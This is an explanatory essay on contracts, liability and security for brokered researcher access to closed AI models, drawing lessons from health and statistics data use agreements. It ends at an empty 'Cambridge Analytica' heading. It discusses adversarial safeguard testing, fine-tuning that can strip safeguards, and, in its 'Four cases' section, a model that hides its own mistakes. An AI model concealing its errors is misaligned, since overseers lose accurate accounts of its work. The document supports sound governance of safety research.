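# Liability, indemnity and security obligations in brokered access to AI models

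## Who signs what when access to an AI model is brokered

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable AI models closed. Customers exchange text with the model over the internet, while its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on the company's machines. Outside researchers who want to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold under attack, need the company's permission and often more access than customers get. In brokered access, an intermediary handles that permission by checking who the researchers are and arranging or hosting their work. The parties use contracts to settle in advance most questions about who is responsible if an approved researcher misuses the model or leaks confidential information about it, or if a test harms a bystander.

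Brokered access can affect five parties. The developer owns and controls the model. The broker vets researchers and arranges or hosts their access to it. The researcher is the person, team or outside evaluation organization, such as METR or Apollo Research, approved to study the model. The host institution is the university, company or institute that employs the researcher and usually signs for them. The outsider is a person or organization that signed nothing but is harmed by the research, such as the owner of a server that a model attacks during a badly contained hacking test.

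*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, listed three main risks of outside access. Researchers could be sued for copyright infringement or breach of contract, developers' trade secrets and controls against misuse could be compromised, and people whose personal data appears in an evaluation could lose their privacy.

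The host institution is easy to overlook because a developer can grant access to a professor whose university has agreed to nothing. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes one such case at a US university, where an AI provider awarded Lavinda, a professor, a 25-seat workspace for a scientific team. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda did so, received an automated ticket, and 18 days later had no substantive reply. Although one case cannot show how common this is, it shows how a broker could end up with a promise from an individual scholar but none from the employer, which has the money and insurance.

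### Why put a broker in the middle

At present the developer usually decides who gets access. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which outside organizations assess its safety work from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people for four months and says OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Anthropic also chose its own evaluators, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but safety researchers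 quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said OpenAI's pilot falls far short of that.

The complaint predates these pilots. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) studied six developers through interviews and public documents and concluded that developers act as gatekeepers who can favor research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. OpenAI acknowledged that the outside experts who tested GPT-4 before release leaned towards English-speaking academics in the US, Canada and the UK. Researchers also had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application.

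Their remedy was an independent body that would select and vet researchers, hand out subsidized access and authorize deeper access through a research interface or a closed test environment. An existing public body could house it, or industry could fund a new one. The designs Harrington and Vermeulen collected differ mainly in how much power the developer keeps. Under a 2022 proposal by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, a review board recommends projects and the developer still decides. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a route to data held by large online platforms, a company can refuse only if it lacks the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. In a third design, from Shayne Longpre and colleagues, several organizations each receive an access key, authorize researchers in their own networks and keep responsibility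 for misuse.

That last design comes closest to a liability rule, because the broker can choose the researchers and in exchange must answer for them. But the proposal, as Harrington and Vermeulen report it, leaves open what "responsibility" means. After an incident, an organization might only lose its key, or it might have to compensate the developer, which is a much heavier burden.

A broker also reduces the number of contracts. Five developers dealing separately with forty universities need up to 200 contracts, each with its own vetting. With a broker between them, they need 45. But a single broker can become a bottleneck, since a researcher it rejects has nowhere else to go. Harrington and Vermeulen warned against leaving outside research to any one organization. The design with several key-holders avoids this problem but requires several vetting processes.

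### What the researcher may do with the model

How much can go wrong depends on what the researcher can access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels of access. At AL1, or black-box access, the researcher sends the model questions, reads its answers and gets minimal documentation. AL2, or grey-box access, adds substantial information about the model and a partial view of its workings, such as the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. AL3, or white-box access, gives the researcher the whole system, including the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer).

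The levels are useful in practice because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues treat time separately, since evaluators may get anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London security think tank RUSI, adopts the three levels and distributes them across seven kinds of access.

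| Kind of access | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Final answers, refusals | Scores for each possible next word, raw written reasoning | Raw activations and outputs |
| Reading its internals | None | Selected activations, some facts about the architecture | All weights, architecture and internal states |
| Changing its internals | None | Fine-tuning | Full power to alter them |
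| Configuration | Basic documentation, if disclosed | System prompts, environment settings | Everything, including deployment settings |
| Training and evaluation data | Minimal documentation | Metadata, evaluation results | Full training data, threat models |
| Tools and surroundings | Basic interface, input and output filters | Running code, wider interface access | Full infrastructure and network setup |
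| Computing hardware | None | Server configuration | Full infrastructure and specifications |

A contract should list the permitted operations by name and not rely on the access labels alone, because sources can classify the same operation differently. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the researcher's own examples, at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues list it under white-box access. A contract that granted "AL2 access" without listing the operations would leave unclear whether the team may retrain the model, and retraining can remove safeguards.

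Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, and put querying and evaluation results at the low end. The report presents these ratings as indicative, since they are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, not incident records. Querying still carries some risk, because someone who can only ask questions can collect enough answers to help train an imitation. Charnock and colleagues also note that next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture.

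### Who can sue whom

Four legal terms come up in every version of these contracts. A breach of contract is a failure to do what the contract requires. If a university promises that its researchers will keep their access keys on managed computers, and a postdoc copies one to a personal laptop, the university is in breach from that moment, even if nobody steals the key. Damages are the money a court orders one party to pay another for a wrong. For a breach of contract, they are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in had the other side kept its promise, so a court awards little for a breach that caused no loss.

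A person or organisation is negligent if it has a legal duty to take reasonable care, fails to do so, and harms someone else as a result. A negligence claim does not require a contract. If a thief takes the laptop and uses the model to wreck a clinic's booking system, the clinic can try to sue the university even though the clinic signed nothing. It would have to show that the university owed it a duty of care and that the university's carelessness caused the loss. Both are harder to show when a criminal did the damage.

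An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events or claims. If the university has indemnified the developer against claims arising from university researchers' use of the model, and the clinic sues the developer over that use, the university covers the developer's losses. Depending on the wording, the university may have to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

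Normally only a party to a contract can enforce it. Common-law systems call this rule privity, and it has exceptions. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets a non-party enforce a term if the contract expressly gives them that right, or if the term purports to benefit them and the parties did not intend otherwise. US courts allow a claim by someone the parties meant to benefit, but not by someone who benefits only incidentally. In both systems, a contract generally cannot impose duties on a non-party.

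### Three ways to arrange the contracts

A university team may want to fine-tune a restricted model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. In the simplest arrangement, the developer signs one contract with the broker, and the broker signs another with the university. A flow-down clause in the first contract requires the broker to impose the same duties it has accepted on anyone it gives access to. If the broker must keep the findings confidential for 90 days, the university must promise the same. The developer negotiates only once and doesn't have to deal with universities.

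Suppose the team publishes its method on day ten, breaching the university's contract with the broker. The developer is not a party to that contract and, unless an exception applies, cannot sue on it. It can sue the broker if the broker agreed to accept liability for what researchers do. If the broker agreed only to pass the conditions on, and did so, it is not in breach, and the developer may have no contract claim against anyone. The broker can sue the university, but may have lost almost nothing itself, because the harm fell on the developer. The broker has a substantial loss to recover from the university only if it owes the developer money, and a broker with few assets may be unable to pay the developer.

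A developer can bring some claims against people it has no contract with, including claims under trade-secret and copyright law. Negligence claims are less useful, because courts in England and much of the US are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in such claims. A developer that wants stronger rights against the university can ask it to sign a short undertaking in the developer's favor, or ask for a term in the broker's contract with the university that gives the developer the right to enforce it.

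The same gap can leave researchers unprotected. If the developer gives the broker a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith within stated rules, the university may be unable to enforce that promise. A researcher can also enter a direct contract with the developer almost without noticing, by opening an account and accepting its ordinary terms of service. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers enforce such terms by suspending or closing accounts, including those of researchers who were testing safeguards. The broker's contract may therefore permit an experiment that the terms of service forbid, so the parties should state in writing which document prevails.

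NIST's *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, a template now in use, has roughly this structure. It is an agreement between an AI provider and NIST, the US standards agency, which tests chatbots by letting people converse with them through its own web page. The provider signs with NIST alone. Contractors build and run the page, but NIST "shall remain responsible for its obligations" whether or not it delegates them, so the provider can hold NIST to account without pursuing a subcontractor. The liability clause leaves claims to federal statutes, so how much the provider could recover depends on those statutes. The stakes are also modest, because the tests involve tasks such as meal planning and NIST gets no access to the provider's systems beyond the authorized activities. The template expires on February 1, 2027, and does not provide for outside researchers to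 pursue their own projects.

Under a three-party contract, the developer, the broker and the university sign one document. The developer can then sue the university directly over the early publication, and the university can enforce the safe harbor directly. This arrangement is slower because the developer's lawyers have to negotiate again with each new university, which undoes much of the reason for having a broker. The contract also has to settle how the broker and the university share a loss that both helped to cause. Otherwise each will blame the other, or the developer will pursue whichever has more money.

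Under a framework contract, the parties agree once on standing terms, such as confidentiality and liability, and then sign a short agreement for each project. The university team's first project agreement might be two pages long and let the team query one named version of the model for six weeks. A second, some months later, might permit fine-tuning inside the broker's own computing environment, with no change to the standing terms. A framework contract is probably the best fit for a broker with many projects, because risk varies so much with the kind of access.

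Who can sue depends on who signs the project agreement, not on whether the arrangement is called a "framework". If the developer, the broker and the university all sign it, and it incorporates the standing terms, each can enforce those terms against the others. If only the broker and the university sign, there are again two linked contracts, and none between the developer and the university.

### No standard agreement

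When Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, there was no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They called access decisions "ad hoc" and found that security expectations were inconsistent and that organizations and agreements used different terms for levels of access. Their proposals include contractual controls, such as safe harbors for good-faith research, but they list these as topics for negotiators and don't draft clauses.

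As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published template agreement for brokered access to restricted models, whether from an industry body, a government institute or the people who propose clearinghouses. The closest to common terms is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for narrower non-disclosure agreements and protection against retaliatory lawsuits. The signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of such terms and add that "far more work will be necessary".

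AEF-1 would also make a poor contract as it stands. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical reading of AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes provisions that are worded as statements to confirm, such as that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A false statement of that kind damages the evaluation's credibility, but the wording doesn't specify what anyone would owe for one. Bak-Coleman also points out that the employment question covers only people working for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone with a pending job offer from the developer can pass. A broker that used the checklist for vetting would need to add questions about recent and prospective jobs.

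The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has addressed practice more than contract terms. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how member firms approach outside assessments. The Forum also acts as an intermediary, but among developers, through a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), very few details of how that arrangement works are public.

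Proposals for an independent broker have paid little attention to liability. Harrington and Vermeulen wanted a public consultation to settle the broker's design, including the length of access, confidentiality and publication, but they did not list liability among the topics. Existing programs often don't specify who is liable either. Lavinda examined ten schemes that give academics AI tools or computing power. Three run through a university or consortium, including one at the University of Toronto that awards credits for Anthropic's Claude. One AI-assisted reading of the public terms found no statement of who is liable in five of the ten schemes, and a separate AI-assisted reading found none in seven. The readings differed over whether a duty to administer an account amounts to liability for what its users do.

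## How data use agreements in health and statistics divide responsibility

Hospitals, research funders and statistics offices have let outside researchers work on confidential records for decades. Their contracts, called data use agreements, set the conditions for using the data. This arrangement is much like brokered access to a model. In both, someone controls a valuable and risky resource, a researcher wants to study it, and the researcher's employer is responsible for the researcher's conduct. Several templates for data use agreements are public, unlike the terms of most model access, so a broker can read them before drafting its own.

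### What US law requires a hospital to put in writing

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, billing clearinghouses and most hospitals and doctors. They may release a "limited data set" for research without asking each patient. To make one, a hospital removes 16 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and full-face photographs, but can leave in towns, zip codes and dates of treatment. Someone who knows that a neighbor had surgery on March 3 might still find the neighbor's record, so the law requires a contract with whoever receives the data.

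The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, prescribes what goes into that contract. It must state who may use or receive the data and what they may do with it, within the limits of research, public health and health care operations. The recipient must also promise to:

- use and disclose the data only as the agreement or the law allows
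- protect it with appropriate safeguards
- report any unauthorized use or disclosure it learns of
- make any agents it gives the data to accept the same restrictions, which is a flow-down clause
- refrain from identifying the records or contacting the people in them.

This short list sets no deadline for reporting, and it doesn't require the recipient to return or destroy the data when the project ends, or individual researchers to sign anything. Data holders can add further terms. CMS's *Limited Data Set (LDS) Data Use Agreement (DUA)*, which covers records from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, also restricts what researchers publish. No table may show a count of between 1 and 10 patients, because two cases of a rare disease in a small county could be enough to identify both people. The organization that signs must hold its contractors and collaborators to the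 same rule.

The regulation also requires the hospital to act if it knows of a pattern of conduct by the recipient that seriously breaches the agreement. The hospital must take reasonable steps to end the conduct. If those fail, it must stop supplying data and report the problem to the US health secretary. A hospital that knows of such a pattern and does not take these steps is itself violating the regulation.

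The consequences of breaking the agreement depend on what kind of organization the recipient is. A covered entity that breaks it also violates the regulation. If the hospital gives the data to a sociology department at a university that is not a covered entity, and the department posts the file online, the department has broken its contract with the hospital, but this part of the regulation adds no penalty. The contract therefore matters most when the recipient is outside the health system, and a model developer would be in the hospital's position with nearly every researcher.

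### NIH's agreement for genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health uses a much fuller contract for human genetic data in repositories such as dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes. NIH is effectively a broker. Research institutions submit the data and certify which uses the participants consented to, and NIH passes those limits on to each new user in an addendum. The parties to NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement are NIH, the lead researcher and that researcher's institution, but not the institution that supplied the data.

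An official with authority to bind the institution has to sign and give an assurance that the departments in charge of ethics review, IT and technology transfer have looked at the relevant policies. Getting that assurance would have been difficult at Lavinda's university because its IT department responded slowly.

The lead researcher must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist. Students and postdocs can work on the data under the lead researcher's supervision and count as "approved users" who must follow the terms. Only the lead researcher and the institution's official sign the request, so NIH makes the institution and the approved users responsible for ensuring that research staff review and agree to the terms. Some universities add their own forms, such as Florida State University's *dbGaP PI Data Access Certification Form* (2022),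 on which each investigator must sign a statement that they have reviewed NIH's terms.

Users may work only on the project they described in their application. NIH publicly posts this description, which is one or two paragraphs long, with the lead researcher's name. Approval lasts a year and is renewable, but a new research question needs a new request. Collaborators at another university must apply separately, though the two teams can exchange the data securely once NIH has approved both. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the project closes and the new employer must apply before the work can resume.

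NIH's ban on identification is broader than HIPAA's. Users may not try to identify or contact participants, or generate material, such as facial images, that would make participants easy to recognize. Researchers can get an exception through an ethics board.

NIH also requires the institution and lead researcher to report a data breach within 24 hours of identifying it, and the institution must send a detailed written account within three business days of that notice. The same deadlines apply to any other violation of the agreement, even if no data was exposed. In January 2025 NIH updated the clause on responsibilities to require users to tell it within 24 hours if they learn that their research could do significant harm to participants, to the groups participants belong to or to US national security. This duty goes beyond privacy and is the closest thing in these templates to a rule about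 dangerous findings.

When the project ends, the users must destroy every copy of the data, including "data derivatives" such as datasets in which they have filled in missing values. The institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data required by a journal, the law or its own policy, but only to support findings already produced. The main confidentiality and security terms continue for as long as that copy exists. NIH can end the agreement at any time for any reason by giving written notice. The agreement contains no indemnity and leaves each party liable for losses from its own activities.

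According to NHS England's *Contract and agreements*, an organization signs one framework contract with the general terms, and then a data sharing agreement for each approved request. A senior person, such as the one in charge of information risk, usually approves the framework contract. An organization that thinks it has broken the terms must stop the activity and then contact NHS England, which sends a receipt. In a serious case, the organization could have to destroy the data and could lose both the project agreement and the framework contract. Since every project depends on the framework contract, one team's breach could cause other departments to lose their data.

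Researchers who work in NHS England's secure environment, where they can analyze records without taking them away, accept a further contract. Under NHS England's *Terms and conditions*, if the documents conflict, the contract form for the service prevails, followed by the service terms, the project agreement and the framework.

### Personal promises in official statistics

Official statistics depend on people answering questions truthfully, and governments promise them confidentiality in return. In the US and UK, criminal law backs that promise and applies to outside researchers as well as government staff.

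The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) lends restricted survey data under license. Its licensing guide (NCSES, 2022) says that only qualified organizations in the US can get a license, so a researcher has to apply through a university or similar body. NIH's approach is similar in this respect, but the NCSES guide also cites three statutes under which someone who discloses or misuses the data can be fined or imprisoned.

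The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, one of those three, lets a government agency treat an outside researcher as its "agent" if the researcher works under the agency's supervision and agrees in writing to obey the laws that protect the data. The researcher's signature matters because the Act's criminal provisions apply to agents as well as to officers and employees. The US Census Bureau also requires researchers to obtain "Special Sworn Status" by taking a lifelong oath of confidentiality before they use its confidential records at a federal research data center.

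Under the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority accredits the researcher, the project, and the organization that prepares the data and hosts the work. Researchers need suitable qualifications or experience, and must take training in the safe use of data, pass a test and sign a declaration. Their accreditation lasts five years, so they can carry it from one project to the next. The Act also makes it an offense to disclose without authority any personal information received in this way. A model broker could copy this separation of checks, with one body vetting people once, another reviewing each experiment and a third certifying the places where the work is done.

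Health agreements rest mostly on a contract with the host institution, while statistical access adds a personal undertaking backed by statute. If a postdoc emails a confidential file to a friend, a hospital with a basic HIPAA agreement can take action against the university, and the postdoc may face discipline at work. Under the census arrangement, prosecutors can also charge the postdoc, and no contract between institutions can remove that risk.

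There are exceptions on the health side. NIH's *dbGaP Approved User Code of Conduct* addresses investigators personally and, for example, forbids them to publish before a dataset's embargo date. NIH's main agreement also invokes a federal statute that restricts what anyone with a copy of the protected data may disclose, whether or not NIH funds them. A private broker can also require a personal signature, but it cannot create a criminal offense, so a researcher who signs its pledge is making another contractual promise, backed by whatever personal assets the researcher has.

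### Meta's research data at the University of Michigan

The Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan, gives researchers access to data from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Of the arrangements described here, this one is closest to brokered model access, because the data's owner is a private company whose products the researchers are studying.

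ICPSR has one set of terms with the data owner and another with the researcher's institution. Under ICPSR's deposit procedures (2025), a data owner can use the standard deposit agreement or negotiate a separate contract between institutions. A guide from SOMAR, ICPSR's social media archive, describes a restricted data use agreement between the University of Michigan and the lead researcher's institution, signed by the lead researcher and a legal representative of the institution. Meta is not a party, so it has the same difficulty suing a researcher's university as a developer whose broker signs the second contract without it.

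The template agreement from ICPSR (2018) limits who can sign. The lead investigator must hold a PhD or equivalent and a post that allows them to lead research. The institution must be a university, research organization, government research arm or nonprofit, and must have a record of handling sensitive data properly. A similar rule for access to models would favor established universities over new evaluation groups, even though some of those groups know far more about testing AI.

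ICPSR also requires every user of its secure environment to accept a confidentiality pledge on the login screen before they can enter. This partly solves the problem of NIH's students not signing the agreement, since everyone who uses the data has personally accepted at least one promise. A model broker could do the same at almost no cost, and the login record would show who had agreed to what and when.

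ICPSR does not let approved teams at different universities share its files with each other, according to The Chicago School's library guide, while NIH allows such sharing. ICPSR's rule makes a leak easier to trace but would hinder a joint experiment. With AI models, the teams could instead work on the same transcripts inside the broker's environment, without sending each other files.

Most of the agreements take up to six weeks to negotiate, and some take three months. Michigan's lawyers review any change in wording that an institution requests, even if they have accepted the same change elsewhere. According to ICPSR's *Applying for Enclave Data* (2025), staff check whether a project would compromise confidential information and do not judge its scientific merit. That limits the archive's power to favor some research questions over others. A model broker could not be quite so neutral, because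 the danger of an experiment often depends on the research question.

ICPSR also has less control over some Meta data than over the rest. Researchers who want data from a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election apply to ICPSR and work only in its environment. Those who want the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, apply through Meta's own system and then choose between Meta's environment and ICPSR's. A developer that promised "brokered access" to a model might mean either arrangement, but only the one used for the election study lets researchers apply without going through the owner.

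### Mozilla's terms

Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has tried to make data access terms more favorable to researchers. Its *New research tech platforms data access initiatives vary widely* describes a scorecard that rates platforms' access programs on 47 criteria, including their terms of use. Mozilla also commissioned a model contract from AWO, a data rights agency. The foundation's *Fairer Terms for Researcher Access to Data* is a proposal that platforms and researchers can adapt, written for the part of the EU's Digital Services Act that covers publicly accessible data.

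It limits the owner's discretion much more than the health templates do. A platform has 21 days to answer a request and can refuse only if it lacks the data or can't technically supply it, if the request falls outside the Act, or if another law prevents disclosure. Ignoring a request is a breach. Researchers try to send the platform a copy of any publication seven days in advance, but the platform has no editorial control. The parties can agree on a longer review to protect people in the data or to guard against serious security threats.

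Researchers may share data with third parties for purposes such as replication. The recipients must confirm in writing that they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data, and they must delete it afterwards. The university or other signatory is responsible for everyone it authorizes to use the data, as if they had signed too.

Two of Mozilla's clauses would solve problems in model access with little change. Its contract overrides any terms of use that the platform presents at login, so a researcher can't lose permission for an experiment by clicking "accept". A new institution can also join the existing contract by signing a short declaration, which takes effect once the platform accepts it. In a three-party model agreement, this would give the developer and each new university direct rights against each other without another negotiation. The declaration mistakenly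 refers to clause 17.1.2 instead of clause 16, which covers new researchers, so any copy of the form would need correcting.

Mozilla also gives the researcher seven days to correct a breach before the platform can suspend access. That is reasonable for a late report or missing paperwork, but it would be reckless if someone had posted the access key to a powerful model on a public website. The €100,000 cap on each side's total liability similarly reflects the fact that the contract covers publicly accessible posts.

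### Which clauses work for a model

Data use agreements mainly protect the people in the records from disclosure. A model can harm people who aren't in any dataset, for example by writing a working computer virus, or by attacking a real server if researchers give it tools and a network connection. The findings also differ, because a health researcher can publish an average and keep the patient records secret, whereas someone who studies a model is often studying the text it produces and may need to publish some of it.

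Many administrative clauses carry over to AI model access with little or no change, because they don't depend on whether the agreement protects a genome or a neural network. The host institution should sign, through someone with authority to bind it, and the agreement should list the users. A collaborator elsewhere should need separate approval, and a lead researcher who changes jobs should need a new signature from the new employer. Fixed terms with renewal, a ban on passing access to others, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting a breach also carry over.

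Other clauses have the right purpose but need new wording. The last column suggests what a model agreement could say.

| Clause | Data agreement | Possible model version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | One described project | The operations allowed, and the harmful behavior the team may deliberately provoke |
| Identification | No attempt to identify or contact anyone | No attempt to copy the model through its answers, and no use of personal data that it reveals |
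| Derivatives | Treat derived datasets like the originals | Treat retrained versions and copied internal data like the model, with separate rules for transcripts |
| Quality of what the owner supplies | The platform says its data is complete and accurate as far as it knows, in Mozilla's terms | The developer states which version it is supplying and how it differs from the public one |
| Publication | No very small counts, in Medicare's terms | Review for dangerous detail, with a deadline |
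| End of project | Destroy the data, apart from a minimum copy | Delete retrained versions and access keys, and keep a protected record of the tests |

The ban on identification needs the most care. Suppose a team has permission to test whether a model will reproduce private information from its training data, and the model produces a real person's name, address and diagnosis. Under a data agreement, trying to obtain that information would be a breach, but here it is the approved experiment. The model agreement should allow the test but forbid the team from looking the person up, contacting them or circulating the details. It should also require the team to report what happened, as ICPSR's *Terms of Use* require when users identify someone by accident.

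Other restrictions would not make sense for a broker to copy directly. For example, applicants to the Michigan archive must confirm that they will use the data for aggregate statistics and not to investigate particular people or organizations. That restriction would conflict with nearly all research on a restricted model, because the research investigates one particular company's product.

Publication rules are harder to set for research on AI models than for Medicare data. Medicare's rule works because it uses a simple numerical threshold, and a table usually supports the same conclusion with a few cells blanked out. There is no such threshold for dangerous text. If researchers report that a model gave usable instructions for making a toxin, readers can't check the claim without the instructions, but publishing them could help someone make it. An independent reviewer could see the full transcript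 while the public version omits it. Mozilla's clause would be a reasonable start, with an agreed extension for security threats and no power for the developer to edit the conclusions.

The importance of the destruction clause depends on the level of access. A researcher who only queries a model holds transcripts, and the developer can end further access by canceling a key, which gives it more control than a hospital has after sending out a file. The developer loses that advantage if the researcher receives the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall released weights and that license terms are often hard to enforce. They cite the alleged use of Meta's openly released models for Chinese military purposes, which the license prohibited. They discuss public release, but a leaked research copy would be just as hard to get back.

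Some clauses for model access would have to be written from scratch. Data agreements have no terms on which tools the protected material may use, who must monitor it while it runs, or who can shut it down, because a dataset doesn't act. The nearest equivalent is NIH's duty to report potentially harmful research, but its 24-hour deadline is far too long if a model is attacking a third party's server. Data agreements also contain little resembling a safe harbor. An approved analysis of health records rarely looks like an attack, but a test of a model's safeguards may look identical to one until somebody checks who is running it. The templates also include no promise of compensation for injured third parties.

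### dbGaP and UK Biobank as patterns

The strongest reason to start from dbGaP is that universities already know how to use it. They have officials who can sign, IT staff who know they are responsible for security, and procedures for renewing and closing projects. A model agreement with the same roles would be familiar to them. dbGaP's public list of projects is also worth copying, because it would let outsiders see whether a broker approved only research that suited developers.

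UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, offers a better example of where research should take place. Like NIH, it contracts with the researcher's institution, but it now provides most access through its own cloud platform instead of sending out files. A similar arrangement for AI models would let researchers retrain a model or inspect its internal workings where the weights are stored, without their university ever holding a copy.

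A broker has good reasons not to adopt either system in full. NIH's rule on seniority would prevent a skilled doctoral student from leading a project, and a small evaluation group might struggle to supply the officials the form requires. The institutions that sign also have reasons to keep NIH's goodwill because it is one of their major funders, and a new private broker could not count on that.

The most serious objection is to NIH's power to end access for any reason. NIH has little to lose if a genetic study reaches an unwelcome conclusion, but a model developer might lose customers or face scrutiny from regulators, and it could use the same power to stop projects that embarrassed it. Mozilla's terms handle that conflict better, because they are written for cases where the owner of the data is also the subject of the research. A workable compromise would let the developer suspend access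 immediately when it has a specific security concern. The developer would then have to give reasons within a few days, and the broker would decide whether to end the project.

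## Misuse by an approved researcher

If a developer can suspend a researcher for misuse, the agreement has to define misuse. Misuse means knowingly using the model, or anything gained through access to it, for a purpose that wasn't approved. That includes transcripts, retrained versions of the model and confidential documents. A researcher who suspects that the agreement forbids a use and avoids checking should be treated as knowing that it does. The definition should be narrow, because an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing can end a career.

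Careless work can break the same contract without being misuse. Hurel and colleagues distinguish adversarial exploitation, in which people deliberately use access to steal, alter or weaponize a model, from unintentional compromise, in which an error exposes the model without anyone meaning harm. A researcher who saves a transcript in a public folder has made an error of this kind, and the university may still owe damages. Hurel and colleagues have a separate category for harm that no researcher intended and that starts with the model's own behavior.

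An honest dispute over scope isn't misuse. Suppose an agreement permits tests of a model's "cybersecurity skills" and a team asks the model to write phishing emails. The team thinks phishing is part of cybersecurity, but the developer thinks it is fraud. If the team worked openly and its reading is reasonable, it did not knowingly go outside the approved purpose. The developer can still tell the team to stop, and continuing after a clear instruction would be misuse.

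Authorized adversarial testing is the kind of research hardest to tell apart from misuse, because the logs may look identical. A team testing whether a model will help with a biological weapon sends the requests an attacker would send, rewords the ones that fail and saves the answers to the ones that succeed. The log records what the team typed and when, but not whether anyone approved the test.

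Labelling researchers' accounts and requests helps a little. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 sets the rules for paying outsiders who report security flaws. It requires researchers to register accounts with an email address from HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, and to add their username to every request. Anthropic can then see who is testing, but a registered researcher could still send requests unrelated to the program. A broker could go further by giving each approved experiment a reference number and a written protocol, so that a reviewer could compare the requests with the protocol.

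### Four cases

Suppose a biologist has permission to test whether a model will explain how to make a toxin, gets a usable answer and sells it. The sale is misuse, even if the buyer never makes the toxin, because the agreement allowed only the test. The developer's logs would show only the test. A contract that forbade improper use of "the model", and didn't mention its answers, might not cover the sale.

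Lending an access key to a colleague is harder to classify. Hurel and colleagues list poorly shared evaluator credentials among the security risks of outside access, and an access agreement should forbid lending keys. But if the colleague only runs the approved tests while the researcher is on leave, the researcher has deliberately broken a security rule without misusing the model, because the purpose hasn't changed. Lending the key becomes misuse if the researcher knows that the colleague wants the model for something else. In both cases the researcher should answer for what the colleague does, because the colleague has signed nothing and every request is logged as the researcher's. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, which make casual lending harder because the colleague needs the physical device.

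In the third case, a team studying how well a model finds flaws in practice software notices that the model sometimes hides its own mistakes, and spends an afternoon asking it more questions about that. This is at most a dispute over scope, since the team used the access it already had and added little risk. If the team then retrains the model to hide its mistakes more often, although the agreement permits only questions, that is misuse under the definition. The team's scientific motive is a good reason for a lighter penalty than the biologist's, but it doesn't give the team permission.

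A broker can prevent most such cases by letting teams investigate unexpected results using operations it has already approved, and by answering requests for anything more within a day or two. HackerOne advises security researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they engage in it. Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. Evaluators could ask at the same time whether the work may continue.

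The fourth researcher finds a way past a safeguard, reports it, hears nothing and publishes. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people who report software flaws described slow replies and disputes over severity, and some academics met with hostility. Anthropic's bounty policy asks researchers not to disclose a flaw to anyone until the company has confirmed in writing. The company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for that confirmation. The policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and people who find ways past the model's safeguards have to email a different address. But if an access agreement applied the same rule to research on safeguards, a developer could block publication indefinitely by not replying.

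Whether the fourth researcher has misused the model depends on what the agreement approved and what the researcher published. If the approved purpose was to find weaknesses and make them public, a paper that describes the weakness but leaves out the working method fits that purpose. The researcher may still have broken a confidentiality clause, which is less serious than misuse. Publishing a method that anyone can copy is much harder to defend, since the researcher knows it will help attackers before the developer can respond. A publication clause that sets a deadline and a rule on dangerous detail would prevent most of these disputes.

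### Cambridge Analytica

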